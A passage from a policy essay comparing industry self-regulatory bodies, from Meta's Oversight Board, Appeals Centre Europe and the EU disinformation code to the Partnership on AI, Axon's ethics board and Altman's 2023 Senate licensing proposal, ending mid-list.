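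In late May, Board co-chair Paolo Carozza announced that Meta would fund the Board through 2028 after all and would keep referring difficult cases to it (*Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). The Board did not disclose the sum, but Reuters put it at $13 million. If that covers only 2028, it is less than half the yearly amount Reuters reported for the 2024 pledge. Engadget reported that Meta had so far handed over only half of the money for 2028 while talks about the Board's future continued (*Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*).

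The Board has continued to criticise Meta. In June 2026, in its first review of an account ban, it raised "serious questions" about due process (MediaPost, *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, 2026). In October it criticised Meta for removing posts linked to the "No Kings" protests against Trump and to the Brazilian election. Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals (Combs, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, 2026).

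Meta has been replacing human moderators with AI. Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees told the *Guardian* the systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people did. Its Oversight Board cannot check that figure because it decides only a few dozen cases a year.

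### A board that a company can ignore or stop funding

Critics object that a board cannot bind a company that can ignore it or stop funding it. The Board's defenders reply that its rulings are public, so defying one would embarrass Meta in front of users, advertisers and governments.

Twitter's Trust and Safety Council is the simplest example of what can happen to a governance body without any protection. Founded in 2016, it had grown to about 100 outside groups and experts who advised the company without pay. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and promised a new council with "widely diverse viewpoints", which would meet before he restored any banned accounts. The next month he restored Donald Trump's account after a poll of users, without convening a council. On 12 December, less than an hour before a scheduled call, Twitter told the old council's members by email that the council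 no longer existed.

Meta's Oversight Board is paid from a trust holding money that the company has already given up, so its members can criticise Meta without losing that year's pay. This protection lasts only until the money runs out, and the Board has more to lose by offending Meta as the end of a funding period approaches. The Board was near the end of such a period when it faced cuts in 2026. The accounting profession's Public Oversight Board had even less protection, because the firms could refuse to pay for a particular investigation.

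In January 2023 Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a live video on Facebook. Meta found that the video broke its rules but left it up as newsworthy. In June Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video because it had promised to follow the Board's binding rulings, but it refused to suspend the accounts. Cambodia's government barred 22 Board members from the country.

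Both parts of that decision drew the same public attention, so embarrassment alone cannot explain why Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the head of government. Meta had promised in advance to obey rulings on single posts, and removing one video did it little harm. A suspension could have lost it access to a national market. The cross-check case suggests that embarrassment can produce larger changes when a leak has already brought press coverage. Meta's policy change in January 2025 pleased an incoming president, and the Board's criticism did not reverse it.

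The reply is therefore right about Meta's record on single posts but weak on nearly everything that loses the company money or political favour. Embarrassment may still have helped keep the Board open. Meta considered ending the Board's funding, but after those discussions became public it promised $13 million, a small sum for a company of its size. The Board acknowledged "frustrations" in its five-year report, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*.

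### Appeals Centre Europe

The Oversight Board's trust also gave €15 million to set up Appeals Centre Europe, a body that does not need Meta's consent. Thomas Hughes, who had run the Board's administration, became its chief executive. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, gives users the right to take moderation disputes to a certified body outside the courts, and Ireland's media regulator certified the Centre in 2024. Because its authority comes from Article 21 of the Act, the Centre can hear complaints about TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, which never agreed to answer to the Oversight Board.

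The law did not make decisions in the EU's out-of-court dispute system binding. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) explains that the European Commission's 2020 draft would have made them binding, but legislators feared handing the work of courts to private bodies. Platforms must cooperate in good faith, but they may reject the result.

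The consequences show in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026). The centre received more than 24,000 disputes in that year, of which 12,400 fell within its remit, and made about 10,300 decisions:

| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the platform after seeing the post | 1,193 | 12% |
| Disagreed with the platform after seeing the post | 1,714 | 17% |
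| Found for the user because the platform sent nothing to review | 7,378 | 72% |

A platform that loses by default at the centre can carry on as before, whereas a court can enforce a judgment against a defendant who fails to turn up. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Three campaign groups won most of their cases about hateful posts, but of the more than 1,000 decisions in those cases, the centre knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out.

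When its staff saw the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. This figure doesn't measure the platforms' overall error rate, because people bring the cases they think they can win, and a few organisations brought many of them.

The system's funding may also weaken it. Eleven bodies now hold certificates. Platforms pay them, win or lose, and users pay nothing. Sullivan and colleagues contrast this with a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which people played a moderation game. The platform's decisions became more accurate when users could appeal to an outside body whose rulings were binding. In that version, users paid a fee, refunded only if they won, and the platform paid for the dispute only when it lost.

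The fee discourages weak complaints much more than strong ones. Let *p* be a user's chance of winning, *v* the value of winning to that user, and *f* the fee charged for losing. Complaining makes sense only if *pv* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. If the fee were €10, a user with a 20% chance of winning would have to value the post at more than €40, while one with an 80% chance would need to value it at only more than €2.50. The fee also gives the platform a financial reason to make correct decisions, but only if the platform doesn't have to pay when it is right.

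No complaints body could keep charging users a fee while they could choose a free competitor. The Irish centre announced a €5 charge but never collected it, and Hungary's regulator dropped its fee of about €10 in March 2026. Fisheries choose and pay the auditors who certify them, which favours lenient auditors. In the EU system, complainants choose the body and platforms pay it, which rewards bodies that attract many complaints. Sullivan and colleagues have a stake in this criticism because they work with a partnership of platforms. Free access also helps people who could not risk even a small fee.

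*Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published for the European Commission in November 2026, concluded that the system works but depends on clearer law and on platforms' good faith. The Commission has stronger tools. On 30 November it accepted Meta's promises to simplify reporting and appeals, made them legally binding, and gave the company four months to comply (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will be able to reach the reporting tool in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20 (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026).

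### The EU disinformation code

In April 2018 the European Commission asked platforms and advertisers to write a code against disinformation and warned that it might propose regulation if the results were unsatisfactory. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed one that autumn. Their promises included cutting off advertising money to those who spread false news and identifying political advertisements. An advisory group of media and civil society bodies complained that the code had no measurable goals or means of enforcement and so did not amount to self-regulation.

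The European Commission reviewed the code's first period and in May 2021 published detailed guidance on how to repair it. In June 2022, 34 signatories presented a new version with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*. Platforms had to report regularly using a common template, but each signatory still chose which commitments to accept.

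Nine academics checked the platforms' first reports, from early 2023, and found that 55% of the written answers were missing or incomplete, according to The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds*. Twitter left the code that May, according to The Verge. No rule prevented it from leaving, and it faced no penalty. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner in charge, warned that Twitter would not escape regulation by leaving, because the Digital Services Act was about to apply.

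The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to elections and public debate, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It also lets the Commission recognise a voluntary code as a way of meeting these duties, an approach the EU later took with its code for general-purpose AI. The signatories of the Code of Practice on Disinformation asked for this recognition, and the Commission and a board of national regulators granted it on 13 February 2025.

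Companies reduced their promises just before those promises gained legal weight. Democracy Reporting International (2025), a Berlin-based nonprofit, counted the commitments and measures each service had accepted:

| Service | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 114 | 72 |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 48 |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 |
| Bing | 75 | 34 |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 |

Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* found that companies had cut their commitments by 31% across the services it examined. Google, YouTube and LinkedIn dropped their fact-checking commitments, according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice*. Meta kept its own in Europe for the time being, despite Zuckerberg's announcement. Some of the dropped measures may have been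 poorly suited to a service. Still, the timing suggests that companies had found it easy to make promises while nobody could enforce them.

Recognition took effect on 1 July 2025, and what a signatory risks has changed in a limited way. The steps are these:

1. An outside auditor checks each year whether a very large platform keeps the commitments it accepted under the code, as well as its duties under the Act.
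2. If the auditor finds a failure, the platform must report within a month on what it will do, or justify doing nothing.
3. The Commission can use the code as a benchmark when it judges whether the platform has reduced the risk of disinformation. Full adherence may count in the platform's favour, according to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025).
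4. A fine follows only if the Commission finds that the platform has broken the Act itself.

Breaking the code is therefore not an offence, and any signatory may still withdraw, as Hermanns (2025) points out in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*. A platform that withdraws still has a duty to reduce the risks and must show by other means that it is doing so. The Act's preamble also lets the Commission take an unexplained refusal to join into account. Under this form of co-regulation, the code is binding only indirectly.

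X, formerly Twitter, left the EU's disinformation code but remained subject to the Digital Services Act. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million, the first fine under the Act, over misleading blue ticks and poor access to data. A larger fine on AliExpress, €550 million, concerned illegal and unsafe goods. Neither fine was based on the disinformation code.

Each platform hires its own auditor, a weakness in the audits that X also exposed. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its competitors, and X replaced it with BDO (Albert 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). Auditors can still give bad ratings. For example, FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for two years running (Scott and Jahangir 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). But a bad rating has little effect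 unless the Commission acts on it.

The code continues to gain members outside the industry. In October 2026 the French group QuotaClimat joined at the Commission's invitation, the first signatory to specialise in climate information (Torrente (2026), in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*). The evidence on the code's results is less encouraging. The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded research network, reviewed the platforms' conduct in the first half of 2024, before the code was recognised, and found a clear gap between what they promised and what they did (Desmarais (2025), in *Big Tech isn't doing enough to fight disinformation, EU body says*). *Accountability in name only*, a survey covering 21 EU countries and published a year after recognition took effect, found that fact-checkers still had little idea how their work influenced the platforms'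 decisions.

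## What separated the bodies that became binding from the rest

Six of the fourteen bodies below became binding at some point: Hollywood's Production Code, the NASD, NERC, INPO, the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) and the ESRB.

| Body | Proposed by | Trigger | Did the threat of law last? | Who could shut out a rule-breaker | Outside audit | Money | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production Code, 1930 | Film studios | Censorship bills | Yes, until 1952 | Studio-owned cinemas | None | Studios | Bound films from 1934 to the 1950s; replaced by ratings |
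| NASD (now FINRA), 1939 | Investment bankers, with the SEC | Court struck down their New Deal code | Yes | Other dealers, later the law | SEC review | Industry fees | Binding by law |
| NERC, 1968 | Electricity companies | 1965 blackout | No | Nobody; federal fines since 2007 | Since 2007 | Members, later electricity users | Binding by law since 2007 |
| Public Oversight Board, 1977 | Accountants | Company collapses, Senate staff report | No | Nobody | Other accounting firms | Accounting firms | Closed in 2002; replaced by a regulator |
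| INPO, 1979 | Nuclear operators | Three Mile Island | Yes | Insurer | Peer inspectors, results secret | Operators | Membership binding through insurance |
| Responsible Care (US), 1988 | Chemical companies | Bhopal | Yes | Nobody | Since 2005 | Members | Voluntary |
| ESRB, 1994 | Games publishers | Senate hearings | Yes, until 2011 | Console makers, shops | Government test purchases in shops | Publishers | Binding through gatekeepers |
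| MSC, 1997 | Unilever and WWF | Collapse of cod stocks | No threat | Retailers | Yes, paid for by fisheries | Mostly label royalties | Binding where retailers insist |
| Network Advertising Initiative, 1999 | Advertising companies | FTC pressure | No, but it returned | Nobody | Promised, no sign of any | Members | Nearly died, then revived; voluntary |
| Global Network Initiative, 2008 | Internet companies and critics | China scandal | No | Nobody | Assessors that companies choose | Dues and fees | Voluntary |
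| Gene synthesis consortium, 2009 | DNA companies | Fear of made-to-order viruses | No, but it has grown since | Nobody | None | Members | Voluntary |
| Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, 2013 | North American retailers | Rana Plaza | No threat | Nobody, for a retailer | Factory inspections | Retailers | Closed in 2018 |
| IPSO, 2014 | Newspaper publishers | Phone hacking | No | Nobody | Never sought official recognition | Publishers | Voluntary |
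| Oversight Board, 2020 | Meta | Election interference, Cambridge Analytica | Yes, in Europe | Nobody | None | Meta, through a trust | Voluntary |

A threat counts as lasting here if lawmakers or regulators were still pressing the industry five years after the body began. Some entries are matters of judgement. IPSO's contracts, for example, let it fine publishers, but it has never done so, and three national titles never joined.

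### A lasting threat of law

Four of the six bodies that faced a lasting threat became binding, compared with only two of the eight that did not, NERC and the MSC. The MSC's label gained its force from retailers while no government was threatening the fishing industry. The recommendations of Meta's Oversight Board remained advisory even though the EU went beyond threats and passed a law.

The threat of government regulation does not itself penalise companies, but it gives them a reason to accept a party that can. The film and games industries show the difference, because the threat eventually ended for both. Hollywood studios lost their cinemas at about the same time, and the Production Code weakened within a few years. Games publishers stopped facing the threat of state sales bans in 2011, but they still needed the console makers, who kept refusing unrated games.

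The broadest statistical evidence comes from *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015) by RSPB, a British bird conservation charity. RSPB searched the web for voluntary schemes of all kinds and found enough information to score 161 of them, just over half from EU countries. It gave each scheme 0, 0.5 or 1 on up to three measures: whether members met the targets, how ambitious the targets were, and how much of the industry took part. Of the 161 schemes, 82% scored 0 on at least one measure. The most common weakness was ambition, where 78% of the schemes scored on that measure got 0.

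Schemes did better when complementary laws or taxes supported them, or when they faced a credible threat of regulation. Of these schemes, 34% reached at least a middling score on every measure that RSPB could assess, compared with 8% of the rest. Schemes that the industry shared with a public authority also did better than those it ran alone, though not among the British schemes.

The gap between 34% and 8% probably exaggerates the effect of a threat. RSPB put threats and supporting laws in one category, so nobody can tell which mattered more. The comparison group included schemes for which it had no information either way, and a scheme that leaves few records may well be a weak one. Some scores relied on the industry's own reports, and fewer than a fifth of the schemes had scores on all three measures. For most schemes, RSPB could not establish what would have happened without them. It also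 campaigns for environmental law, so its conclusion that voluntary schemes rarely replace regulation suits its cause. Coglianese and Nash, who have no such cause, came to a similar view in *Motivating without Mandates*, a review of voluntary environmental programmes. They concluded that the most effective ones depend on community pressure and regulatory threats. When studies do detect an effect, it is usually small.

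Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American factories covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to police their own compliance. Factories were more likely to keep the promise when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment, and factories with poor records were the least reliable. Steady supervision, such as the SEC's over brokers, therefore looks more useful than threats made at a Senate hearing.

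Case studies support the same conclusion, but it is hard to prove from them. Héritier and Eckert (2008) examined self-regulation in Europe's paper and plastics industries and wrote of agreements made in the "shadow of hierarchy", meaning the prospect that government will step in. Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie (2021), in *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, compared films and video games, radio and television advertising, and airline booking systems with today's platforms. They concluded that self-regulation combined with a credible threat of law may work better than government intervention alone. Their contrasting case is American banking before the 2008 crisis, when governments had removed most of the rules and the banks made almost no effort to restrain themselves.

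Cusumano and his colleagues call their sample small and exploratory. The banking case supports the claim that self-regulation needs a threat, but not the larger claim that self-regulation combined with a threat works better than ordinary regulation. Testing that would require a comparison with industries that governments regulated directly. The RSPB's data can't be used to test it either, because every scheme in the data was voluntary to some degree.

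### Refusing to do business with a rule-breaker

Five of the six binding bodies had a gatekeeper that could shut out the companies they oversaw. The exception was NERC, which Congress gave the power to fine companies instead. None of the other eight bodies had such a gatekeeper. Having a gatekeeper predicts which bodies became binding better than any other factor, but partly by definition, since only law, a contract or a gatekeeper can make a body binding. That leaves the question of why a gatekeeper keeps turning business away.

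An insurer has the clearest motive to enforce a body's rules, since it pays when a carelessly run plant has an accident. Console makers and supermarkets worry about angry customers. A cinema owner loses ticket sales by refusing a popular film, and in 1953 enough owners decided that following the Production Code was not worth the loss. Walmart similarly stopped insisting on the Marine Stewardship Council label when Alaska's politicians protested.

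Companies also seem better at policing the firms they trade with than at policing each other. The retailers in the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety expelled 178 factories, but nobody could expel a retailer from the market. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes the same pattern in the American chemical trade, where manufacturers and distributors had separate codes.

From June 2000 the manufacturers' association ranked its members from 1 to 191 on some parts of its code, Responsible Care, and circulated the list among them. Some companies reportedly resigned under pressure to improve, but the association said it had expelled nobody.

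The distributors, who buy chemicals in bulk and deliver them, adopted their own code in 1991. Responsible Care obliged manufacturers to check on distributors, and the manufacturers' contracts let each do so in its own way. Distributors wanted a single inspection in place of many. Their association suspended several members that missed its first reporting deadline in 1992, and all later complied and rejoined. It expelled three in 1995 for refusing to send their policies to an outside checker. After it made visits by independent auditors compulsory in 1998, it expelled nine more for refusing them.

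By April 2000 the auditors had checked more than 120 distributors and told three to fix their systems and pay for another check. A group of 18 manufacturers also paid for stricter inspections of distributors that handled especially dangerous chemicals. These inspectors would watch a lorry being unloaded, whereas an auditor on an ordinary visit might confirm that the distributor had a written procedure for it.

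In what Nash calls "lead industry regulation," large, well-known companies set rules for the smaller firms around them. Firms wanted to stay in the distributors' association because losing its approval could mean losing their suppliers, so the association could risk expelling members. But it refused to name the firms it expelled, and when Nash wrote, nobody had tested whether the distributors' code reduced pollution.

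Lenox and Nash (2003) compared who joined four American industry codes: two in chemicals, one in forestry and one in textiles. They found that a credible threat of expulsion helped keep a code from attracting its industry's dirtier firms. This fits Lenox's argument, based on Responsible Care, that trade associations' schemes are only as effective as their explicit penalties.

Informal groups have sometimes enforced their rules by sabotage. Lenox cites New England lobster fishers who cut the buoys from the traps of anyone who overfished. A trade association cannot do this, and the law treats gatekeepers differently depending on who they are. An antitrust case ended the studios' joint control of cinemas, while the NASD could deny trade discounts to outsiders because Congress had expressly allowed it. A console maker that decides what may run on its own machine raises fewer legal problems than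 competitors that agree to shut out a rival.

### A second disaster

The 2003 blackout gave NERC's standards the force of law, and the Enron and WorldCom scandals led to a public regulator for accountants. But a second disaster does not always make regulation binding. New York's 1977 blackout produced only a federal power that nobody used, and the phone-hacking scandal ended the Press Complaints Commission but left newspapers free to design its replacement, IPSO. Nor is a second disaster necessary, since the NASD and the ESRB both acquired force without one.

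Much depends on what lawmakers have ready when a crisis happens. NERC's bill was already written by the time of the 2003 blackout. Leveson's recommendations relied on a costs rule that ministers never brought into force. Once a scandal has faded, an industry can stop a reform just by blocking the remaining step.

### Few firms with one reputation

Trade associations usually lobby for their members, and policing those members risks driving them away. Of the thousands of American trade associations, Nash counted only about seven with environmental codes. Most of the seven represented industries that sell mainly to other businesses. People who live near a chemical plant see the risk, but the benefit comes to them through other companies' products.

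Medicines are also chemicals, and a 1998 study attributed more than 100,000 American deaths a year to their side effects. But the drug industry had no plans for a code. Its reputation was much better than the chemical industry's, and patients feel the benefits of medicines directly. The textile industry's association had a code, but it was optional. About a third of its members took part, mainly suppliers to brands such as Gap and Levi's that had codes of their own.

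A few very large firms dominated the chemical, oil and forestry industries. Large firms are the most visible, so they bear much of the damage when their industry's reputation falls, and they can afford the fixed cost of writing a code. The oil industry's association launched its code in 1990, a year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and the public's view of the whole industry worsened.

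This explains which industries create such bodies better than it explains which bodies become binding. Chemical companies shared a reputation, yet their code was voluntary. A few large accounting firms dominated the auditing of public companies, but one firm's disgrace did not threaten the others the way a reactor accident threatened every nuclear operator. The NASD disciplined thousands of separate dealers, since the number of firms matters less when Congress has decided who must obey.

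### Outside audits

Published results seem to have changed shops' behaviour in the American games market, where the FTC named chains that sold adult games to children. INPO, however, keeps its ratings secret and is still one of the more effective bodies in the table, because the insurer and other chief executives see the ratings and can act on a bad one.

Studies of environmental programmes have produced conflicting findings about audits. According to RSPB, *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2008), by Darnall and Sides, pooled nine studies of American programmes and found that participants did not improve their performance significantly more than non-participants did. RSPB also cites a comparison of twelve agreements in six European countries, which found mixed results.

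A weak average can hide good results in a minority of well-run programmes. In *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that those with more rigorous internal rules did more to improve their members' environmental results and finances.

Independent checking is one likely factor. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* examined ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's environmental effects that requires outside certification. Among the thousands of American factories sampled, those that adopted the standard were already cleaner than others and improved further afterward. Responsible Care had attracted dirtier firms. But when it introduced compulsory certification, before-and-after tests showed no discernible effect on emissions or accidents.

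One possible reason is the certificate's commercial value to the company. In September 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that they would require their direct suppliers to obtain ISO 14001, according to Nash. The chemical association tried to persuade the carmakers that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford insisted on an independent audit. The association could not offer its members contracts with Ford. Some of the effect credited to audits may therefore come from customers' demand for them, and a study of factories that chose to join cannot fully separate the two.

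### Independent money and outside votes

Independent funding more often followed legal force than caused it. The 2005 law that made NERC's standards binding also shifted its funding to electricity users. FINRA is funded by fees from the industry it disciplines, and INPO by its member operators. Meta's Oversight Board is the clearest counterexample to the idea that independent funding brings authority, since it has had a protected trust from the start but has almost no power beyond individual posts.

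Funding affects whether a body uses its powers more than whether it becomes binding. The accounting firms stopped the Public Oversight Board's investigation of their investments by refusing to pay for it. IPSO's dependence on publishers' funding may help explain why it has never opened the kind of investigation that could end in a fine, though its board gives other reasons.

Giving outsiders votes has done little to make a body binding. The outsiders on the Global Network Initiative's board cannot expel a company without company votes. INPO became binding with a board of utility executives. The NASD bound dealers for more than fifty years before public members gained a majority on its boards, a change made to remedy its failures.

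Unions in Bangladesh gained more from the Accord's right to arbitration than critics of the internet companies have from their seats on that board. The Accord is not in the table because unions and labour groups drafted it.

### Binding rules can still be bad rules

A binding body makes companies follow its rules, whether the rules are good or bad. The Production Code kept romance between black and white characters off American screens, and the studios' cinemas enforced that ban along with the Code's other rules. The NASD had legal authority the whole time Nasdaq dealers were overcharging investors, and it used that authority against the dealers' smaller competitors. A voluntary body would have had less power to enforce the ban or to act against those competitors.

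Voluntary bodies have also done some good. Factories under the Alliance completed about the same share of their repairs as those under the Accord. Responsible Care's members probably had fewer accidents, though they did not pollute less.

RSPB offers an arithmetical example that helps to separate force from benefit. Suppose a government wants an industry to cut a pollutant by 20%, and a voluntary scheme adopts the same target. Half the firms join, and 80% of those meet it. If the firms are the same size and the rest do nothing, the industry's total cut is

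0.5 × 0.8 × 20% = 8%.

A law or a gatekeeper can raise membership and compliance to 100%, and the cut then reaches the full 20%. But a body's members may also bargain down the target. Even with full membership and compliance, a target of 7% would achieve less than the voluntary scheme did with partial membership and compliance. This is a risk when companies write the rules that will bind them. In Europe, platforms dropped nearly a third of their commitments under the disinformation code shortly before it gained legal weight.

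High compliance rates can mislead. The International Food and Beverage Alliance, a group of multinational companies, promised to limit advertising to children, and monitors it hired found that members kept their promises more than 90% of the time. But children saw only slightly less advertising for unhealthy products. The members accounted for a fairly small share of the world's packaged food sales, and their pledges typically covered only programmes where children under 12 made up at least 35% to 50% of the audience.

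The cross-industry studies measure whether companies behaved better or met their targets, while the table records whether a company that broke the rules could avoid being held to them. A study could show that rigorous programmes work well on average without showing how any of them became rigorous.

### What fourteen cases can support

Fourteen cases are too few for much statistical confidence. If a lasting threat of law made no difference to whether a body became binding, a random choice of six threatened bodies from the fourteen would include at least four of the six binding ones about one time in six (469 of 3,003 possible draws). Responsible Care's place in the threatened group is debatable, because legislators soon passed much of what its code covered. Moving it to the unthreatened group more than halves the probability, to about one in sixteen (126 of 2,002).

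Even that calculation assumes a fair sample, but this one consists of bodies that people remember, whether for a scandal or for lasting. The Individual Reference Services Group, the Online Privacy Alliance, BBBOnLine and the Privacy Leadership Initiative would be largely forgotten if a privacy group had not written their history. Adding these four to the table would cut the binding share from 43% to 33%. Nobody has a full list of such bodies, and RSPB's web search would also have missed those that vanished without leaving a record.

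The predictors also tend to occur together. The brokers had a standing regulator, a way to shut out dealers and supervision of their discipline, all from the same Act of Congress. The nuclear operators had a federal regulator, a common insurer and a shared fear of the next accident. Hollywood lost its cinemas and the threat of regulation within a few years of each other. The most informative cases are those where some factors were present without others. The ESRB kept its force when the threat of sales bans ended, and the MSC gained force with no such threat. NERC spent decades with an obvious shared interest but no means of punishing anyone. These cases suggest that a gatekeeper or a statute matters more than a threat alone, but there are only three of them, from very different industries.

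The column showing who proposed each body is less reliable than it looks. Senators demanded game ratings before publishers produced them. A Harvard professor suggested an independent court for Facebook ten months before Zuckerberg announced one, and a presidential commission called for the nuclear industry to police itself when the operators were already planning to. Companies benefit from presenting a concession as their own idea, and campaigners benefit from claiming the victory. Counting a body as the industry's proposal may therefore credit companies with features that outsiders forced on them. When companies had more control over the design, they tended to leave out or weaken the strongest parts. The retailers in Bangladesh dropped the unions' right to arbitration, and the British publishers made their regulator's fines harder to trigger.

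## Bodies and promises of the AI companies, 2016 to 2025

AI companies began setting up governance bodies years before chatbots caused public alarm about AI. Between 2016 and 2025 they founded an industry association and a partnership with their critics, appointed outside ethics boards, and made two sets of safety promises to governments. When these began, a company could ignore any of them without being penalised under a law or contract or by a gatekeeper. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, written by independent experts, is backed by law.

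### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI in September 2016. Suleyman (2016), writing for Google's DeepMind laboratory in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, said the partnership would be a forum for open discussion and would work out best practices. The founders also announced that the group "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies" (quoted in Fortune 2016). No government was close to regulating AI at the time, so preventing a law was probably not the main motive.

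Apple soon joined the five founders. The by-laws give companies and non-profit organisations equal numbers of seats on the board, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. Directors approve the overall strategy and new members, but do not decide the findings of individual projects. Each company partner donates yearly but may not tie its donation to a particular project. In 2025 companies supplied 53% of the revenue and philanthropies 47%, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). These rules make it harder for a company to suppress an unwelcome finding, but the partnership can only make recommendations, so companies can still ignore its findings.

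Two members left in 2020. Baidu, the only Chinese member, cited financial constraints, although IndiaAI, an Indian government website, noted the growing tension between China and the United States. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in October after about a year. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role was shrinking and that the partnership had not changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society regularly. Access Now also wanted bans on technologies such as facial recognition, which a body that includes the companies selling them was unlikely to recommend. All six original company funders are still listed as partners.

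The partnership's purpose has widened. It began with working groups on subjects such as fairness and safety, and in 2020 it launched a public database of AI failures, which now holds more than 1,000 reports. In 2023 it published guidance on releasing general AI models safely and, according to its own timeline, entered "the policy sphere". It later took part in drafting the EU code. Informing officials is not necessarily lobbying, but it departs sharply from the founders' plan to stay out of policymaking.

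Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*, which contains that timeline, also lists examples of the partnership's influence. DeepMind adopted the partnership's recommendations on hiring people to label data, and 16 organisations, including OpenAI, Meta and TikTok, described how they had used its framework for AI-made media. Conversations among members in 2019 inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which writes a technical standard for recording where an image or video came from. These are all the partnership's own claims, and the practices involved cost companies fairly little.

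In July 2026, after ten years and with more than 150 partners, the partnership announced a "progress hub" where organisations will record what they are doing to make AI trustworthy. It also plans an annual report on whether those actions work. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said in the announcement that the field had plenty of principles and that "what it lacks is proof" (Partnership on AI, 2026). The public will be able to use the hub from spring 2027, but the organisations will write their own entries, much as chemical companies once assessed their own progress under Responsible Care. The partner list in the 2025 annual report includes OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not Anthropic.

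### Google's council and Axon's board

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member outside council on AI ethics. Kent Walker (2019), Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would meet four times that year, discuss problems such as facial recognition and publish a summary. Its members included a philosopher, a privacy researcher, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

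One member declined the invitation within a week, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. Google employees published an open letter demanding James's removal and called her views "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", according to Fortune (2019). Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

Protests by Google's employees ended the council, which had no power to stop a Google product. A year earlier, employee protests had also led the company to let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage lapse. After those earlier protests, Google published the AI Principles that the council was later supposed to help it apply. In February 2025 it removed the principles' pledge not to build AI for weapons.

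Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board that lasted much longer. Over four years the board persuaded the company to keep facial recognition off its cameras and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Its members could also see products before the public did and warn legislators about them.

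In May 2022 Axon's AI ethics board voted 8–4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. It had studied the question for more than a year, considering only cases in which a drone might spare a police officer from firing a gun. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones for schools and other public places. The board's operating principles required Axon to consult it first, and its chair, Barry Friedman, had begged Smith to do so.

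Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that the company stopped work on the project. The resignations and the publicity they brought achieved what the vote had not, but the effect did not last. That September Axon set up a new advisory council under one of its own executives. The council advises on "a limited number of products per year". The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website and that the company was still exploring armed drones. In July 2023 Axon bought a drone maker.

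In December 2025 Axon also began testing facial recognition on police body cameras in Edmonton, Canada, the Daily Herald reported. Smith called the test early research, not a product launch. Axon's board had therefore kept the technology off the company's cameras for about six years. Its advice influenced the company while the chief executive did not strongly want to do the opposite, and Axon's customers, shareholders and regulators had no right to make the company follow it.

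### Altman's proposal for a licence

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were in charge. According to the transcript, U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman proposed three:

1. A new agency would license any AI work above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
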